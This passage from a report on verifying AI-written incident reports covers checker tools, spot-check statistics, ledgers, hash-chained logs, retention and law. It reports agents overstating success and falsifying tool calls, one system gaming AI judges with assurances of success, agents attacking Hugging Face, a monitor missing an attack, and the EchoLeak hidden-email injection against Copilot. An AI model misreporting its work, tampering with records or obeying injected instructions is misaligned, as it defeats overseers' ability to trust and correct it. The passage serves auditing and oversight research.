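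The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give several hundred engineers the log of ten events and a report on it, then ask them to make the decision that matters here, whether the agent should keep its access. Each engineer's report would be severe or mild, carry a human's name or a model's, and come before or after the log. By comparing the eight combinations, researchers could measure the effects of persuasion, automation bias and anchoring separately.

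### Hochstein's argument

Most of these studies look at what a report does to its reader. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures on the blog Surfing Complexity, worries about what happens when nobody has to write it. *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026) makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Writing a report is how people work out what happened, because they discover the gaps in an explanation when they try to put it into words.
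2. People who generate a report skip this work, and if they wanted to save effort on the writing, they are unlikely to put much into checking.
3. Generated code has to pass tests, and a diagnosis during an outage either helps to end it or doesn't, but no such test exposes a wrong report.
4. Generated incident reports are therefore more dangerous than generated code.

Hochstein objects to having a model write the explanation in a report, but not to using one to gather the material, which can be tedious work. A model might invent a connection between two systems or miss a real one, and it won't talk to the people involved.

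Some people who do the work support the first premise. One of Google's analysts told Kramer and colleagues that writing summaries "forces me to zoom out of the details of a case" and helps to verify that the investigation answered its original questions. Le and colleagues at Datadog similarly worried that engineers would no longer learn by writing. This evidence is all testimony, because none of these studies planted a contradiction in an incident file and compared how often people noticed it when they wrote the report themselves and when they edited a draft.

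The evidence on the second premise is mixed. Google's analysts spent nearly as long editing as writing and corrected at least one factual error in 59% of the drafts, so they did check them. But they were in a study that asked for a factually correct summary, and an engineer with a deadline might do less. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. An engineer who checks a draft about the ten events might correct "all 12 tests pass" and still not notice that the draft never mentions the password.

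Hochstein's third premise is too favorable to code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants missed 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

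A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest a weaker version of Hochstein's contrast that is easier to defend. Defective code may eventually fail in front of its users, whereas a false incident report can sit in an archive for years without causing any visible failure, so its readers get fewer reminders to be careful.

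Even if the first three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because an error's danger depends on the harm it does as well as on how likely it is to go unnoticed. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did serious damage, but everyone could see the result. A false postmortem might only waste an afternoon, or it might lead a company to leave a dangerous agent with access to production. None of these studies compares the two kinds of harm, so Hochstein's ranking is a judgement about what usually happens.

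One reply is that Hochstein compares generated reports with careful human ones, and people often write poor reports. Google's analysts found details in the model's summaries that their colleagues had left out, and some of the human summaries contained errors. In one, a colleague had reported that attackers compromised a whole cluster of machines when they had compromised only one machine. People also have interests to protect, as Vigilant's advice to police officers about licence-plate readers illustrates. And because reports take a long time to write, a human one may arrive too late for the decision it should have informed. This is a strong reply about the quality of the finished text, but it doesn't answer the first premise, because writing even a late and partial report has usually forced somebody to go through the evidence.

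Another reply, that a draft frees time for checking, has little support from the studies so far. The time that Google's analysts saved was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and Volvo's engineers reported more effort with summaries. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings among clinicians who used AI drafts to answer patients, though many of them felt less burdened. Any time a draft does save could also go to the next incident instead of to checking.

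Hochstein's concession about gathering material fits the evidence better than either reply, because the practitioners at Westermo valued the log entries even when they rejected the diagnosis. A company could have a model assemble the timeline, with a log entry for each event, and require the person who signs the report to explain the cause in writing. The head of engineering would then know that at least one person had tried to make the explanation fit the evidence.

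## Checking a report against the log

A timeline that cites a log entry for each event is easier to check than ordinary prose, because the reviewer knows where to look. But to find omissions, the reviewer has to search the log for material events the report left out. This usually takes far more work, because a report may make forty claims about a log with thousands of entries.

### From the report to the log

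Suppose a report on the ten events makes four claims and cites an event for each:

| Claim | Cited event | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 tests passed | 4 | Compare the numbers | Rejected: 11 passed |
| The agent deleted 340 rows from production | 6 and 7 | Compare the system and the number | Accepted |
| The agent tried to repair the damage | 9 | Judge whether the restoration supports this | Accepted |
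| The agent alerted the engineer on duty | 11 | Retrieve the event | Rejected: there is no event 11 |

Only the claim about repairing the damage needs judgement. A short program could check the other three, provided the report cites the right events. Event 7 alone would not support the claim about the deletion, because its entry refers to the production database only as "there".

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes software called Sauron that works in much this way. Sauron grades an agent's work against a list of requirements instead of checking a finished report, but a company could turn each claim in a report into a requirement. One model searches the transcript and the final state of the agent's files and accounts. It proposes statements, each with a type and a location in the record. The software retrieves whatever is at that location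 and rejects the statement if it can't retrieve anything. It compares exact statements, such as dollar amounts, with the stored values. If a statement needs interpretation, a separate model call judges it using only the statement and the retrieved passage, so the first model's reasoning can't affect the verdict. Sauron issues a receipt with each verdict that lists the evidence behind it.

In one example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies that it has done so. The saved report lists the Amazon total as $1,147, but the total in the account data the agent retrieved is $1,832.48. Sauron reads both figures and marks the requirement that they match as unmet.

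Sanayei and colleagues ran Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol on 2,586 requirements that people had already graded. It found 97% of the requirements that the agent had failed to meet, and 94% of the failures it reported were real. They then removed parts of the system and repeated the test on a smaller set. Removing access to the transcript lowered F1, which combines those two rates, by 0.15, while removing the separate check on each statement lowered it by only 0.03 and reduced the cost by 40%. Using a model instead of software to compare exact values made no difference to the score, though exact claims were fairly rare in this test.

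Sauron's grades differed from the human graders' on 65 requirements. All but three of these differences came from how the requirement was read, not from what the evidence showed. A claim such as "the migration went well" can also be read in different ways, so the writer should restate it as something specific before anyone checks it.

### How often agents' reports fail

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied the same public collection of developers' sessions as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. They began with claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They sorted 339 of these claims into eleven kinds, in four groups.

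| Group | Kinds of unfaithful claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | Wrong quantities, actions or check results | 13.3% | "Pending todos: 6 → 14", when there were 10 |
| Misattributed evidence | Wrong source, object or version | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the previous version |
| Overstated success | Unfinished work, unhandled conditions, or a partial result offered as proof | 69.3% | "Done", after sending the changes to the wrong repository |
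| Faulty explanations | Unsupported causes or incorrect technical rules | 12.4% | Blaming one audio component for silence without isolating it |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one group. They may differ from the shares among all unfaithful claims, since users can challenge only the errors they notice.

To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues took a separate random sample of sessions and checked 435 reports. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%), and three or more in 57. One researcher labelled the claims and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful only if the record contradicted it or it clearly went beyond what the record established, so a missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. The sessions come from public projects whose developers had agreed to record them, so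 the rate inside companies could be different.

Unfaithful claims often appeared alongside real evidence. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed a branch, but the pull request was tracking a different repository. Another agent reported "All clean" after running a tool that looks for faults in code. It had cut the tool's output down to a single line, which gave the number of files checked and ended with "No fixes applied". That line proves that the tool ran, but not that it found no faults. A checker that only confirmed that the cited events took place would pass both reports. It must also establish whether the evidence concerns the same object, version and conditions as the claim.

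### What a score of 93% means

Yang and colleagues also built an automatic checker called FaithDetector. It gives GPT-6 Astra a report and the transcript leading up to it, along with guidance based on the kinds of error in the table above. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material with a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. They scored both on 2,356 claims, and the published rates imply these counts:

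| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is built from precision and recall. FaithDetector flagged 463 claims, of which 421 were unfaithful, so its precision is 421/463, or 90.9%. It caught 421 of the 484 unfaithful claims, so its recall is 87.0%. F1 combines the two:

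F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 88.9%

The same calculation for faithful claims gives 97.2%, and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Macro-F1 is useful because most claims are faithful. A checker that approved everything would judge about 79% of these claims correctly, but its macro-F1 would be only about 44%. A reviewer should still look at recall for unfaithful claims separately, because a checker with a macro-F1 of 93% missed 13% of them.

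Some of FaithDetector's mistakes are debatable. In one report, an agent claimed that installing some packages had created a file. The transcript showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded. The researchers accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never confirmed that the file was there, and a strict reviewer might agree.

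Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels may share errors with the detector, in which case the score would overstate the detector's performance. The comparison also doesn't show that the list of error types caused the improvement, because the two procedures differed in other ways.

### A checker that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had much less success with the model they used to match claims to the log when their fixed rules could not. They tested it by judging 99 claims by hand without seeing its verdicts.

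| | Model accepted | Model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Human accepted | 29 | 7 |
| Human rejected | 37 | 26 |

The model and the human agreed on 55 claims. Given how often each of them accepted claims, chance alone would have produced about 45 agreements. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (55 − 45) ÷ (99 − 45) ≈ 0.19

The model also tended to accept too many claims. It accepted 59% of the claims the human rejected but rejected only 19% of those the human accepted. In one case the human rejected, an agent had reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only searches through the test files and no test run. The model estimated that 35.3% of claims overall were unsupported, from which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich concluded only that the true figure was probably higher.

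Several differences could explain why FaithDetector did better, though nobody has tested which mattered most. It ran on a far more capable model than Claude Haiku 4.5, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. Their model also checked only the claims that the rules had failed to match, which were presumably the harder ones. FaithDetector had instructions to look for particular kinds of error, while their model checked whether anything in a list of actions supported the claim.

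Without the hand check, the researchers would not have known that their checker was unreliable. A company that uses an automatic checker should also check a sample of its verdicts by hand, including many claims that the checker accepted. People tend to look at the claims it flags, so they will notice false alarms but not misses.

### How much a spot check finds

Suppose a report has 40 claims, 3 of them unsupported, and a reviewer checks 10 at random. The reviewer misses all three if they are among the 30 unchecked claims:

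(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) ≈ 0.41

The probability of finding at least one unsupported claim is therefore about 0.59. If the reviewer checks 20 claims, the probability rises to 0.88. The reviewer may send the report back after finding one unsupported claim, but the probability that a check of 20 claims finds all three is only about 0.12.

An automatic checker can go through all 40 claims. If FaithDetector's error rates applied to this report, it would on average flag two or three of the unsupported claims and about one supported claim. The reviewer would then have three or four claims to look up, and could spend the remaining time on a random sample of the claims that passed. The claims the decision depends on are worth checking by hand either way.

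Spot checks work much less well on the log. Suppose 5 of its 10,000 entries record material events, and a reviewer reads 200 entries at random. Each material event has a 98% chance of being outside the sample, so the reviewer has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of finding at least one. The reviewer would need to read about 1,300 entries for a 50% chance, and about 4,500 for a 95% chance.

A filter can greatly improve these odds. If a program picks out 400 entries that involve production, deletions, passwords or alerts, and all five material events are among them, someone who reads 200 of the 400 at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one. But the filter will find only the kinds of event that somebody thought to include.

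A reviewer who finds nothing can still put an upper limit on how common a problem is. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, works through an example with 456 runs of a customer-service agent for a phone company. The agent never broke a rule against making more than one tool call per message. The runs covered 114 tasks, with four attempts at each, and attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other. Counting each task once gives a 95% upper limit on the rate of violations:

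1 − 0.05^(1/114) ≈ 2.6%

Treating all 456 runs as independent would give 0.66%, which is too optimistic. Treating log entries as independent causes the same problem, since a reviewer may learn little more from a hundred entries produced by one repeated command than from a single entry.

### Ledgers written in advance

A company can have a model condense the raw record, rather than sample from it, before anyone knows what they will need to look for. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, call the result a ledger. In the version that worked best, a model wrote a chronological account of every action, with its targets, amounts and outcomes, and gave no verdict. Another model call later used only the ledger to judge whether an agent had broken a particular rule.

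A ledger can help reveal omissions because its writer has not seen the report. The head of engineering could check the report for every production access, deletion, password use and alert listed in the ledger. A ledger of the ten events should include the opening of the password file, so it would be easy to see if the report didn't mention that file.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested ledgers on 900 transcripts from three collections of agent tasks. They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that the checker gives a higher suspicion score to a run that broke the rule than to one that didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On rules that combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned, a small model reading ledgers scored 0.78. The same model and a larger one both scored 0.71 when they read the full transcripts. Ledgers were also cheaper when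 the company had several rules to check. Checking a long transcript against eight rules took about 50,000 tokens with a ledger, including the tokens used to write it, and 240,000 without. For a single rule, the ledger cost slightly more.

Ledgers did worse when the evidence was in long files or command outputs (0.77, compared with 0.90 for full transcripts) and on rules about what a message said. In tasks where both the agent and the customer could act, the ledgers often failed to record which of them had done something. That is a serious weakness in an incident investigation, because an entry like "340 rows deleted" would leave out who deleted them, just as a badly framed report would.

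Another version of the ledger, with fixed sections, combined ten purchases into one line and lost an amount that a spending rule depended on. Any fact a ledger leaves out is also missing from every later check, so Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the original transcripts. They did not test agents that try to hide evidence from the ledger's writer.

A company may not need a model to answer simple questions. When the logs recorded the details of each tool call, a script that listed the calls with their names, amounts and addresses scored 0.96 on rules about a single action, compared with 0.94 for the ledger. The script was no better than guessing on rules that combined several facts. A company could use it to find every deletion in production, but would need another method to check whether the operator had asked for them.

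### Planted events and second reports

To estimate how often its reporting model misses events, a company can plant some in copies of old logs. If it plants 20 unauthorised deletions and the model reports 17, the model misses about 15% of events like these. The company should also run the model on copies without the planted events to see how often it raises false alarms.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron with 637 such pairs. It caught 97% of the planted faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean copies. Two other systems with access to the full transcript caught 84% and 74%, with false alarms on 13% and 7%. They did especially badly when an agent's claims conflicted with the final state of the files. Giving a model the whole record therefore does not ensure that it compares the right parts.

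Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. On a separate collection of real agent errors, Sauron located 73% of the errors that people had marked in general tasks and 43% in programming tasks. These figures are not directly comparable with the 97%, because locating an error is harder than noticing that something is wrong. They are still a reason to treat detection rates for planted faults as optimistic.

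Another method is to have two models report on the same log without seeing each other's work. Suppose one report mentions eight material events, the other mentions six, and four events appear in both. The first report contains four of the second report's six events, so it seems to find about two-thirds of what there is to find. The estimated total is then:

8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12

The two reports mention ten different events between them, which suggests that about two events are missing from both. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It works only if the two models miss events independently. If they miss the same events, their reports will have more events in common and the estimate will be too low. With six shared events instead of four, the estimate would be 8 × 6 ÷ 6 = 8, and the reviewer would wrongly conclude that nothing was missing.

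In Huang's telecom data, the benchmark's scoring and a monitor trained on those scores were not independent sources. The benchmark failed 231 of the 456 runs, and the monitor flagged 161 of those, whereas about 93 would be expected if the two were independent. Huang counts sources that share labels as a single source. In 30 runs, the agent restored a phone line even though it had seen that the contract had ended. The benchmark scored 22 of these runs as successes, and the monitor flagged none of the 30. Huang's methods flagged 407 runs in total. Huang warns that the other 49 are not evidence of compliance, because each method checks only for certain kinds of failure.

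A second report also has to draw on the log. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's outside opinion of Anthropic's account of its own risks, but bases it solely on Anthropic's internal version of that account. Reviewers working this way can find weak arguments and contradictions, but they have little chance of discovering an event that the company left out.

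### Anthropic's two searches

A check can miss incidents if it leaves out some of the transcripts, however carefully the others are read. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The review relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a batch of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed the batch in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, dating from January.

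Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage selected the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the four known incidents is a useful test, much like finding planted events, but a small one. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, the result rules out only detection rates below about 47%. The test is also easier than it looks, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it ran the wider search. The first stage could pass on only transcripts with signs of internet access, so the search could miss an agent that deleted customer records from an internal database.

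A reviewer should ask which logs a search covered before asking what it found. The reviewer can check the coverage by comparing the number of runs searched with a count from another source, such as the company's computing bills.

### The checker is also an AI

If a company can't trust a model to write a report, it may also have reason to doubt a model that checks one. Adding a third model to check the second leaves the company with the same doubt about the third.

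A model can check a report's cited claims without needing another model to check its work, because checking a claim is a much smaller job than writing a report. The writer has to search the whole log, decide what matters and put it into words, while the checker only compares one claim with one passage. A person can repeat that comparison in seconds by opening the same passage. If the claim is exact, a simple program can replace the model, for example by comparing "12 tests passed" with "11 pass and 1 is skipped".

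The checker doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it makes different mistakes from the writer. In Yang and colleagues' test, about 21% of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector, a checker that was itself a language model, reduced that share to about 3% (63 of 1,893) among the claims it let through.

The improvement disappears when the writer and the checker share a misunderstanding. If both think that "No fixes applied" means a tool found no faults, the checker will approve the error every time. The same reasoning can also bias both. Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning led one of Anthropic's monitors to judge its attack harmless, and the monitor flagged far more of its actions once the researchers removed that reasoning. But in another incident, Anthropic found that the same monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm it was causing. It is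 safer to run the checker both with and without the written reasoning, and have a person look at any case where the results differ.

Showing the checker only the claim and the evidence has a similar drawback. It protects the checker from misleading context, like the one in which Mythos 5 overlooked signs of the real internet, but some claims can't be checked without context. The agent that reported a "deployed and healthy" service had a real health check to cite, and the checker could find the error only by comparing version numbers. So the checker should also receive the version each piece of evidence refers to and any later changes to the same object.

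If a developer also uses the checker in training, the model may learn to pass its checks without reporting accurately. Yang and colleagues mention a system that learned to insert assurances of success into its output, which raised its scores from AI judges without making it more accurate. They also warn that rewarding a model only for avoiding false claims encourages it to leave things out. To limit both problems, a company could keep one checker out of training and use it only for audits.

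The answer to the regress objection is weaker for omissions. To find a missing event, the checker has to search the log and decide what matters, so the company has to trust it nearly as much as the model that wrote the report. The company therefore has to rely on scripts to find the kinds of event it can name in advance, planted events to measure what the models miss, and models from different developers to make it less likely that the writer and checker miss the same things.

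### Which checks reach framing

Checking claims one at a time can't detect a slant in a report whose statements are all true. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) shows that a model can struggle even when it is given the opposing evidence. An AI agent received 2,335 claims, mostly about climate and other public issues, each with a set of evidence, and had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, contradicted it, was insufficient or was mixed. It classified 67.6% of all the claims correctly, but only 44 of the 192 with mixed evidence. That category includes claims that professional fact-checkers had labelled as cherry-picked. A slanted incident report would be harder still to judge, because its citations would leave out the opposing evidence.

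Huang notes that checks on an agent's actions have the same limit when someone selects true facts to mislead. A ledger or a second report can expose the selection because it contains facts that the first writer left out. It may not expose slanted wording, though, and a second model may well choose the same soft phrases as the first.

To detect slanted wording, a company has to look at how the report affects its readers. It could give the report to one group of engineers and a plain table of the same facts to another, then compare their decisions. If the facts are the same, any difference between the groups must come from the presentation or from chance. With 20 engineers in each group, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the difference were large, such as 14 votes for suspension in one group and 6 in the other. Models could stand in for the engineers at much lower cost, but they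 may not react to wording as people do.

Few companies would do this for every incident, but it could be worthwhile for a report template they use hundreds of times. For a single report, the head of engineering can read the ledger first, write down a provisional decision, and then read the report. If the decision changes, they should be able to name the fact that changed it and find that fact in the log.

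## Whether the log can be trusted, kept and seen

A check against the log is only as reliable as the log. If someone had changed event 7 to read "34 rows" before the head of engineering opened it, a false report of 34 deletions would pass the check and an accurate report of 340 would fail it.

A reviewer needs the log to have integrity, meaning that nobody has altered or removed an entry since the software wrote it. The log must also be complete, with an entry for every event that matters to the decision. Somebody must keep it until the reviewer asks for it, and the reviewer must have access to it. These conditions can fail separately. The log of ten events would be incomplete if the database software didn't record when somebody reads a table, even if nobody had altered the log. A reviewer also can't use an intact and complete log if the company deleted it after a month, or if only the vendor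 can open the server it is on.

### Chaining entries together

Engineers can protect a log's integrity by making it append-only, so that software can add entries but nobody can change old ones. A hash chain makes it possible to detect a breach of that rule. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, the smallest change gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

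hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, entry *n*)

Here is a chain of three events from the invented log. The hashes are also invented, and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|
| 6. The agent connects to the production database | none | 3fa1 |
| 7. The agent deletes 340 rows there | 3fa1 | 9c02 |
| 8. An alert fires | 9c02 | e77b |

If someone changes 340 to 34, event 7 no longer produces the hash 9c02. They could replace the stored hash with the new one, but then event 8 would not match, because the software computed event 8's hash from 9c02. Removing event 7 also breaks the chain at event 8.

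Somebody who controls the whole log can get around this by recomputing every hash from event 7 onwards. They can also cut off the end, since events 6 and 7 form a valid chain without the alert. The usual defence is to keep sending the latest hash to somebody outside the company. If an auditor holds e77b, a rewritten or shortened chain will end in a different hash.

The auditor normally learns nothing about the events from the hash. But if a value is easy to guess, an outsider can find it by hashing every likely value until one matches. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) prevents this by mixing a secret random number into each private value before hashing it.

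A hash chain protects an entry only once it is in the log. If the agent copied the customer table between events 6 and 7 and the database didn't record it, the chain would still be valid. It would also be valid if a mislabelled server had written "staging" in an entry about production, because nobody had changed the entry since it was logged.

### What no later check can recover

ClaimReceipt is a design for records that let an outsider check claims about tests of AI agents. Zhu and Chang begin with a general condition. Let φ(*r*) be the record that a run *r* leaves behind, and *c*(*r*) the truth about some claim in that run. The record is sufficient for the claim only if, for every two possible runs:

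φ(*r*₁) = φ(*r*₂) implies *c*(*r*₁) = *c*(*r*₂)

A log is enough to check a claim only if the claim is true in every run that would leave that log, or false in every one. Suppose the two missing rows were test entries in one run and customers' accounts in another, and both runs left the same ten lines in the log. The claim "the company lost customer data" is false in the first run and true in the second, so no checker, however capable, can settle it from the log alone. The same log is enough to settle the claim that the agent deleted 340 rows, so whether a log is complete depends on the claim being checked.

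The condition covers every possible run, even the unlikely ones, so it is a standard for proof. A reviewer who knows that production rarely contains test entries can reasonably believe that the missing rows belonged to customers. But that belief rests on knowledge from outside the log, and a report should make this clear.

Zhu and Chang applied the condition to 12 claims about simulated trades between software buyers and sellers, such as how much a seller earned. The final outcomes were not sufficient for any of the claims, even with the transcripts added. Among other things, the transcripts lacked the private values that the buyers placed on the goods, so they couldn't establish whether a buyer had got a good deal. A fuller record of each trade, opened for an auditor, was sufficient for six claims. The complete ClaimReceipt record was sufficient for all 12 by construction, because Zhu and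 Chang designed it to fit those claims. They do not claim that it is sufficient for hidden intentions.

ClaimReceipt also checks for missing runs. In one test, Zhu and Chang signed a list of 30 planned trades before the first one began. When they withheld the final record of one trade, their software reported that it could not confirm that the set was complete. The record-keeping added 0.021% to the models' running time and used 9.9 kilobytes per trade. A company could give every agent run a number before it starts and require a closing record for each number. With such a list, Anthropic might have noticed sooner that its first search had missed a batch of transcripts.

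The list can't reveal a run that nobody registered. In the prototype, one operator controlled the keys for drawing up the list, registering the trades and auditing them, so the roles were only technically separate. A company that wanted outsiders to trust its list would have to give at least one of the keys to somebody else.

### The record of the Hugging Face attack

The record METR and Redwood Research used to investigate the attack on Hugging Face had several faults. The most serious was that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls. The investigators found only small and obvious falsifications, but could not rule out subtler ones.

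A reviewer who doubts what a model wrote would normally check it against the recorded tool calls. If an agent can falsify those, the reviewer needs a second record that the agent can't reach. Hugging Face's own log was one, because it came from the victim's systems. Another could come from a monitored gateway, a single point through which all of an agent's network traffic must pass. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, recommends such a gateway for any network access an agent needs. If the gateway recorded a connection that the transcript lacked, the reviewer would know that one of the two was wrong.

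Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its computing environment had been reset. METR estimated the loss using the agents' message board, which separately recorded some of the same activity. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The second figure is lower because a transcript in the dataset can lack the part where the agent wrote a message.

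Anyone with two overlapping records can repeat this test, but it covers only activity that should appear in both. An action that was not recorded on the board could also be missing from the transcripts without affecting the estimate.

Agents may also have been able to alter the board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, since by July 19 they had obtained administrator permissions on the machines that ran it. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed, and thinks it unlikely that they changed the record materially. If OpenAI had regularly stored hashes of the board's contents somewhere the agents couldn't reach, the investigators could have checked whether the record had been changed.

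How OpenAI selected the transcripts also mattered. For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. A set chosen this way consists largely of attackers, so it can't show how many of the agents on the board stayed out of the attack. A report based on it could have been faithful to the transcripts but still have described an unrepresentative group of agents. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board, and the investigators expanded and revised their report significantly.

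### How long the record lasts

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that companies store, by default, everything that goes into and comes out of the model and the software around it, including web pages the agent read and any written reasoning. They would also record the time of each entry and the version of the model. They would keep all this for a fixed initial period, and longer if somebody needed to investigate.

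When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept its users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. A short default is a weakness because nobody can ask for an extension until they know that something went wrong. Hoefer describes how a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. It evidently still had a record of the test, but under a 30-day limit it would have deleted that record before detecting the incident.

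Ezell and colleagues propose keeping logs for longer from the start where incidents are more likely or could do more harm, for example when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. The same reasoning would apply to the agent in the invented log once it could open a file containing a production password. But the company would have to know the file was there, and it presumably didn't.

Complete logs also carry a risk because they contain users' private data. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements with some business customers not to store their data by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible in such cases, and suggest that developers be strict about who qualifies. For everyone else, they would put a redacted log in the incident report and give investigators the full one on request. This protects users, but most readers of the report will not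 see the full evidence behind it.

The log alone may not be enough, because replaying an incident requires the same version of the model and its software. Anthropic could rerun its own incidents to test what its models had believed. METR couldn't do the same with the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure programmes that let investigators use the original system if an incident is serious enough.

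### Access on the company's terms

OpenAI was generous with access by industry standards. It shared over a thousand transcripts, which it said were unredacted, and invited the investigators back twice when they found gaps in the data. METR could pass on less to the public.

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only thirty of them in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased others, marking each paraphrase with curly braces and adding angle brackets where it was unsure what the agent had meant. This marking is good practice, and other writers of incident reports could copy it, but readers who want to judge an agent's state of mind from the paraphrased passages have to rely on METR's interpretation.

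OpenAI could also redact any information that wasn't already public. METR states at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement is useful because whoever makes it has seen the redacted material, but readers have to trust that person's judgement and independence. METR says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

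The two organisations had also agreed in advance on seven questions, which did not include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's own investigation was any good. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they could ask only for data they had reason to think existed.

Withheld material can change a reviewer's conclusions. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who checked every sentence of the public version against the public evidence would have had no reason to revise their view of the monitoring. METR's best guess was still that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because of its models' limited capabilities.

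Outsiders usually see much less than METR did. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Public notices describe what could happen but omit the logs and reasoning that would help explain why. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have recognised the text as malicious and followed it anyway. These explanations call for different fixes, and outsiders can't tell which is right.

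*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports a different complaint about access, that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood. Critics ask why the companies don't hire established incident-response firms, which have more experience with break-ins. But a company could set the same limits on quotation, and keep the same right to redact, with any investigator it invites, so changing the investigator would not by itself let the public see more of the record.

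### What laws and guidance require

The main legal texts and the federal guidance treat evidence and reporting differently.

| Text | Evidence | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Documentation of serious incidents | Serious incidents without undue delay |
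| California's SB 53, frontier models | Unredacted originals of certain published documents, kept for five years | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Notify the government, coordinate with those affected and share information publicly |

The EU's high-risk category includes systems that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. The logging duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most such systems. The six-month minimum can also run out before anyone finds an incident. The fourth incident that Anthropic found in August 2026 had happened in January, so a company that kept its logs for only six months might already have deleted them.

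The Act also protects evidence after a serious incident. The provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes.

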